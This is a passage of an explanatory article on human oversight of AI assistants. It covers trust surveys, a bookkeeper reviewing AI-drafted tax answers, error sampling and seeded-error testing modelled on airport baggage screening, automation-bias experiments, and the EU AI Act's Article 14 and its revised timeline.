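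| Everyone else (60%) | 3.0 | 0 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| Average | 3.20 | +0.08 | −0.40 | 2.88 |

Average trust falls by about 0.3 points, and even the daily users trust AI less than before. They end at 3.3, but would have ended at 3.1 without the assistant. Researchers could detect this effect with a panel only if the news affected both groups equally, and people who use an assistant every day might well discount the news.

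Even without bad news, the effect of use could be too small to notice in a national average. The Reuters Institute found 44% trust among users and 17% among non-users. If use caused the whole difference, doubling the share of people who use chatbots for news from 10% to 20% would raise overall trust only from 19.7% to 22.4%. Simon and colleagues generally disregard differences of up to 2 points in their surveys, so this 2.7-point rise would barely count as a change.

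A rise in average trust would be just as hard to interpret, because assistants have become much more capable since 2024, and people who judged them purely on results should have come to trust them more. Average trust among developers fell anyway, perhaps because they had come to expect more from the tools or were giving them harder work.

### Trusting answers and fearing the consequences

Many opinion polls cover AI's effect on society rather than the accuracy of its answers. The bookkeeper could believe that her chatbot is excellent at tax and fear for her job for that reason. Someone else might expect AI to cure diseases but never believe a chatbot's medical advice without checking it.

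Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. But 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. The age groups that used chatbots most were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society.

| Age | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect on society |
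|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 66% | 48% |
| 30 to 49 | 61% | 39% |
| 50 to 64 | 42% | 38% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% |

Pessimism about AI's effect on society is different from distrust of chatbots, so this table does not show that use destroys trust. In the 2025 Reuters Institute survey, which asked about the answers themselves, 54% of people aged 18 to 24 who had seen AI-written search answers trusted them, compared with 46% of those aged 55 and over. The surveys cover different countries, but it is quite possible that young adults both trust AI's answers more and worry more about its consequences.

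Comparisons between age groups are also weak evidence about individuals. Within each group, the people who use chatbots could be more optimistic than those who don't, even though the youngest group is the most pessimistic overall. Older adults were also more likely to say they were unsure about AI's effect on society (21% of those aged 65 and over, compared with 8% of those under 30), which leaves fewer of them to give a negative answer. Some groups of heavy users are hopeful. About 70% of Asian Americans use chatbots, and more of them expected a positive effect on society (30%) than a negative one (24%).

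## What the evidence implies for people who oversee the systems they use

Suppose the bookkeeper moves to a larger firm, where an AI assistant drafts 200 answers a day to clients' tax questions. She approves or rejects each draft before it goes out. She has trained for the job and can spot most mistakes when she reads carefully. About 2% of the drafts are wrong, or four a day on average. In her first week she rejects three of these a day. Six months later she rejects only one, although the assistant has not improved, and the other three go out to clients.

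### Finding out what went wrong

If familiarity is the cause, she still reads the drafts, but they feel right to her because she has read thousands in the same style. Her employer could test this by giving her old drafts with known errors, half of them reworded so that they no longer sound like the assistant. If she catches more errors in the reworded drafts, familiarity is probably affecting her judgment. The employer should then stop relying on her opinion of the assistant and ask an accountant who doesn't use it, or look at clients' complaints and corrections from the tax office. But an outside accountant costs money and may miss mistakes that only someone who knows the client would notice.

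If a reviewer approves an assistant's drafts out of habit, she clicks "approve" before she has thought about them. Her firm's records might show that she spends a few seconds on each draft, however long or risky it is. Asking how much she trusts the assistant could miss the problem, because her opinion of it may not have changed. Telling her to be careful may not help for long either, since the same screen will keep prompting the same click.

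Changing the situation should work better. The employer could send out simple answers, such as filing deadlines, without her approval. She would then review only the 40 drafts a day that involve penalties or large sums, and would have to type in the amount at stake in each. She would have fewer decisions to make, and they would look less alike. But any mistakes in the other 160 would reach clients unseen, so this makes sense only if most of the serious errors are in the 40. The employer could also move her to other work for part of the day, or have her write her own answer before she sees the draft.

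She may also be reading carefully but never hearing about the errors she misses, in which case she is probably counting them as successes. Asking her to estimate the error rate would reveal this. If she says that one draft in 200 is wrong, she is counting only the errors she notices, which are a quarter of the real number. A colleague could correct her estimate by scoring a random sample of the drafts she has approved and showing her the results every week.

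More than one of these things may have happened. Scoring a sample is a sensible start in any case, because it shows how many errors she is missing.

### How many drafts to score

If a share *p* of drafts are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* drafts contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a 2% error rate, a sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Rarer errors require a larger sample.

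| Error rate | Drafts needed for a 95% chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A colleague who scored 15 drafts a day would finish 149 in ten working days, which at five minutes each is more than 12 hours of work. Someone who overlooks half of the errors would need 299 drafts to have the same chance of spotting one as someone who notices them all.

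Finding an error takes far fewer checks than measuring the error rate. If the colleague finds three errors in 149 drafts, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, the firm would have to score roughly 1,100 drafts from before the change and 1,100 from after.

The bookkeeper sees about 4,000 drafts a month, far more than a sample of 149, but her impression depends on the errors she notices. Suppose one draft in 500 wrongly tells a client that they don't have to file a tax return, and these drafts read so smoothly that she notices only one in five. The assistant would make this mistake about eight times a month, yet in one month out of five she would notice none of these errors and couldn't tell that month from one without any.

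A sample of 149 has only a 26% chance of including an error this rare, so it is not much help. The employer can instead measure what share of errors she catches. If she rejects one wrong draft a day, the assistant may have made only one error, or it may have made four and she caught a quarter of them. The employer can tell which is more likely by seeding a known number of errors among the drafts and counting how many she catches. If she catches a quarter of the seeded errors and rejects one real error a day, the assistant is probably making about four a day.

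### Seeded errors in baggage screening

Many airports already use seeded errors to test the screeners who check X-ray images of baggage. A system called threat image projection adds stored images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was one of these fakes. Real bombs are extremely rare, and people are worse at spotting things they seldom see, so the fakes are meant to keep screeners alert as well as to measure their performance. In the European Union, screeners who find too few of the fakes have to take extra training.

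Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these fake threats, which 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. They wanted to know how many each screener had to see to get a reliable score. Reliability here is the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. When the fakes were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is usually considered the minimum. Researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and that took 214 fakes per screener on average.

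If the bookkeeper's employer seeded errors in 3% of her drafts, she would see six a day. She would reach 100 in about 17 working days and 214 in about seven weeks, assuming that scores for reviewing text behave like scores for reviewing X-rays. The employer would also need a way to keep the seeded errors she missed from going out to clients.

To see whether the scores reflected real ability, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners who were better at finding the fakes were also better at finding real items. An increase of one standard deviation in the score raised the odds of passing a covert test by almost half. But screeners found only 79% of the real items on average, lower than their hit rate for the fakes, so a screener who finds 90% of the fakes will probably find fewer than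 90% of real threats.

One reason may be that some of the fake images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images. After correcting for how the researchers had picked the images, 34% had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed something implausible, such as a weapon where no terrorist would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays, but only 8% of those of packed bags.

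Seeded errors in text could be too easy to catch in the same way. A changed digit may be easier to spot than a plausible misreading of a tax rule. If the bookkeeper catches 80% of the seeded errors but only 25% of the real ones, her employer will conclude from her one rejection a day that the assistant makes about 1.25 mistakes a day, when it makes four.

Screeners' scores also rose over the four years. They may have become better at their job or learned to recognise the fakes, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. As most screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to tell them apart, and by the last half-year it took 189 fakes to reach the minimum reliability. The scores also left out false alarms. A reviewer who rejected half of all drafts would catch many seeded errors but also reject a lot of good work.

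Buser and colleagues tested whether seeded threats measure performance well, but not whether they improve it. They also mention that once the system shows that a suspicious item is not one of its fakes, a screener may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. The screeners changed position about every 20 minutes, as is common at airports, but the study did not test whether this rotation helped them find more threats.

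### Practising with failures

Telling operators that a system can fail may have less effect than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check each diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs before accepting it. They had spent about four hours learning to use the system and find faults without the aid, and had passed a test on another day. The researchers told all of them that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check it.

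For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students accepted that last diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen the aid fail at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the students who had not seen a failure, 20.4% accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. If longer use had made students less careful, more should have made the mistake after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, but the totals were nearly the same, at 6 and 5. But with so few mistakes, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and even the longer session lasted only about two hours.

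Among students who used the aid for the longer period, those who had seen it fail looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, and the others looked at 92.0%. The failure also lowered their trust, which slowly recovered as the aid kept working, but their checking stayed almost perfect. An employer who measured only trust would conclude that the effect of the failure was wearing off, although these students were still checking more carefully than the others.

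The checks did not always work. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had looked at all the information they needed to recognize the error, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The bookkeeper's employer could therefore mistake looking-but-not-seeing for careful review if it checked only whether she had opened the relevant tax guidance. Asking her now and then what the guidance said would be a better test, though it would take more of her time.

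People who experience a failure may also learn to watch only for that kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 people supervised a similar simulation with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the aid failing to raise an alarm, while the others only heard that it might fail. Those who had experienced missed alarms monitored the alarms more closely and overlooked fewer faults. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and were as likely to accept a wrong one.

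If the same is true of tax questions, showing the bookkeeper drafts with wrong figures might not make her more alert to drafts that omit an important exception. Her training would need examples of each kind of mistake, and her employer can provide these only for the kinds it knows about. The effects of training may also fade. Reichenbach and colleagues tested students on the same day they saw the first failure, but the bookkeeper has to stay alert for years.

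### Answering first

In their 2021 paper *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues used what they call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people so that they think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by making them commit to their own answer first. According to Ventura and colleagues, besides reducing overreliance, committing first can help people and AI do better together even when the AI also explains its advice.

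Writing all 200 answers herself before seeing the assistant's drafts would take the bookkeeper so long that her firm would gain little from having an assistant. She could instead do this for ten randomly chosen questions a day, though it works only for questions she can answer. The drafts could not influence her answers because she would not have seen them yet, and she could look more closely wherever the two disagreed.

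People can also abandon a correct answer after committing to it. In the experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), participants answered each question before seeing the AI's advice. In one task, doctors made medical diagnoses. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis and was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower.

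### Arguments against the AI's own advice

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether an assistant could reduce such mistakes by responding to how much a person trusts it. Each participant worked through 30 problems. Lay people answered school science questions, and doctors chose between four possible diagnoses for each patient. The researchers set the AI's accuracy, which was 71% in most of the experiments. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

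When a participant's trust was above 8, the AI added one or two reasons why its advice might be wrong. When trust was below 5, it added an explanation that supported its advice. Each version of the experiment had 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

When trust was high, the counter-arguments reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. When trust was low, the supporting explanations made people less likely to reject good advice. The largest improvement reported, a 38% reduction in "inappropriate reliance", comes from these low-trust moments, so we can learn little from it about someone like the bookkeeper, who may trust her assistant too much. Inappropriate reliance is also an unusual measure, because it adds the share of wrong advice that people accepted to the share of right advice that they rejected.

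In a further experiment, lay people worked with a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, instead of a simulated one. When their trust was high and the model was wrong, 56.4% of those who had disagreed with it switched to its answer without any extra explanation, compared with 42.4% when they saw an argument for the other option. That reduction is worthwhile, but people still accepted a large share of the wrong advice.

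Showing counter-arguments every time helped less. When the AI was overconfident and people's trust was high, it even led to worse decisions than showing none. Srinivasan and Thomason think people may stop reading counter-arguments closely once they appear with every answer. If so, the bookkeeper could soon start skipping a warning that appears at the bottom of all 200 drafts.

A forced pause was simpler and also reduced overreliance. When trust was high, people had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could decide. But showing a message that the AI was "thinking" when trust was low had little effect. If the bookkeeper had to wait ten seconds for every draft, she would spend about 33 minutes a day waiting, and she might well look at something else in the meantime.

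These experiments are hard to apply to her work. Participants learned the correct answer after every problem, while she seldom does. They also had to keep reporting how much they trusted the AI, which would be tedious in a real job. The researchers tried to estimate trust from people's earlier results with the AI instead, but the estimates from their best method had a correlation of only about 0.5 with what people reported, and none of the methods was good at detecting very high or low trust.

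The researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the AI but compared only the moments when trust was high or low. Counter-arguments can change how much people trust the AI, so the high-trust moments in one group may involve different people or questions from those in the other, which would make the comparison less reliable. Improvements were generally smaller when the researchers counted every case in which the person and the AI had disagreed.

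High trust can also be warranted. If an assistant is right far more often than its user, the user should accept most of its advice, and a counter-argument could lead them to reject a good answer. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems could respond to a mismatch between trust and the AI's accuracy, rather than to high trust itself. Those systems would need to know that accuracy, which again means scoring a sample.

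### When daily use makes a better overseer

Daily use can teach people where a system goes wrong, though most of these remedies treat experience with a system as a problem. Some drivers in the cruise-control simulator, for example, learned from a single problem when to pay closer attention, and experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent may have learned when to step in.

Knowing where an assistant tends to make mistakes could help a reviewer catch more of them. Suppose a new reviewer reads all 200 drafts with equal care and catches half of the errors. The bookkeeper has learned that three of the four daily errors are in the 20 or so drafts about foreign income. She reads those closely and catches 90% of the errors in them, but she skims the rest and catches only 20%. The firm then switches to a new version of the assistant that makes just as many mistakes but in different places.

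| | Errors about foreign income | Errors elsewhere | Caught by the new reviewer | Caught by the bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 3 | 1 | 50% | 73% |
| After the update | 1 | 3 | 50% | 38% |

The bookkeeper reads most drafts less carefully than a beginner does, but her experience makes her a much better reviewer until the assistant is updated. The same experience then makes her a worse one. To prevent this, her employer would have to tell her when the assistant changes, and she would have to keep checking some of the drafts she normally skims. With a few random checks a day, she would eventually find that the assistant was making errors in different places.

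The reviewer also needs to have learned correctly where the assistant makes mistakes. If nobody tells her about the errors she misses, she will know only where the obvious ones occur, and may skim the drafts with subtle ones. Even if she knows exactly where to look, she needs enough time to read those drafts and the authority to reject them. If her employer judges her by how many drafts she approves in an hour, her knowledge may make little difference.

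Experience doesn't remove the problem by itself. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and beginners check automated systems too little when they have other tasks to do, and practice alone does not prevent this. In a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not pointed out. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong advice from an AI made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced seemed the most likely to follow it.

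Experience in these studies mostly means years in a profession, and a radiologist could have read mammograms for 20 years without using an AI system. Knowing the work helps a person recognise a wrong answer, but she can better guess where the wrong answers will be if she also knows the system. An overseer ideally has both kinds of knowledge, and may lose her knowledge of the work if she stops doing it herself. Answering a few questions a day without the assistant would also keep the bookkeeper in practice.

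### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in recruitment, so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, which the European Commission publishes in its *Article 14* guide, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it.

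The article also mentions automation bias by name. Companies must supply the system so that overseers can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on what it produces. This applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the law leaves room for judgment about what is enough. The article does not require seeded errors or scored samples, or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

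The experiments suggest that people need more than an awareness that the system can be wrong. In the spacecraft simulation, everyone had heard that the aid could be wrong and that they should always check it, but a fifth of those who had not seen it fail still accepted the wrong diagnosis. The review of complacency and bias concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though the failure experiments suggest that the right kind of training can reduce it.

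Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act puts the duty mainly on the companies that provide AI systems and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. The bookkeeper's employer, for example, decides how many drafts she reviews in a day and what else she has to do, and a warning from the assistant's provider would change neither. Laux and Ruschemeier also think that a requirement to make people aware of something would be difficult to enforce.

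Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each confirm it separately. If their mistakes were unrelated, two reviewers who each miss 20% of false matches would together miss only 4%. If the same lookalikes fool both of them, the second reviewer adds much less. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

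These rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) postponed them so that standards and support would be ready first. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final amendment, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Listed systems on the market by the 2027 date will have to comply only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an older recruitment system for years without Article 14 applying to it.
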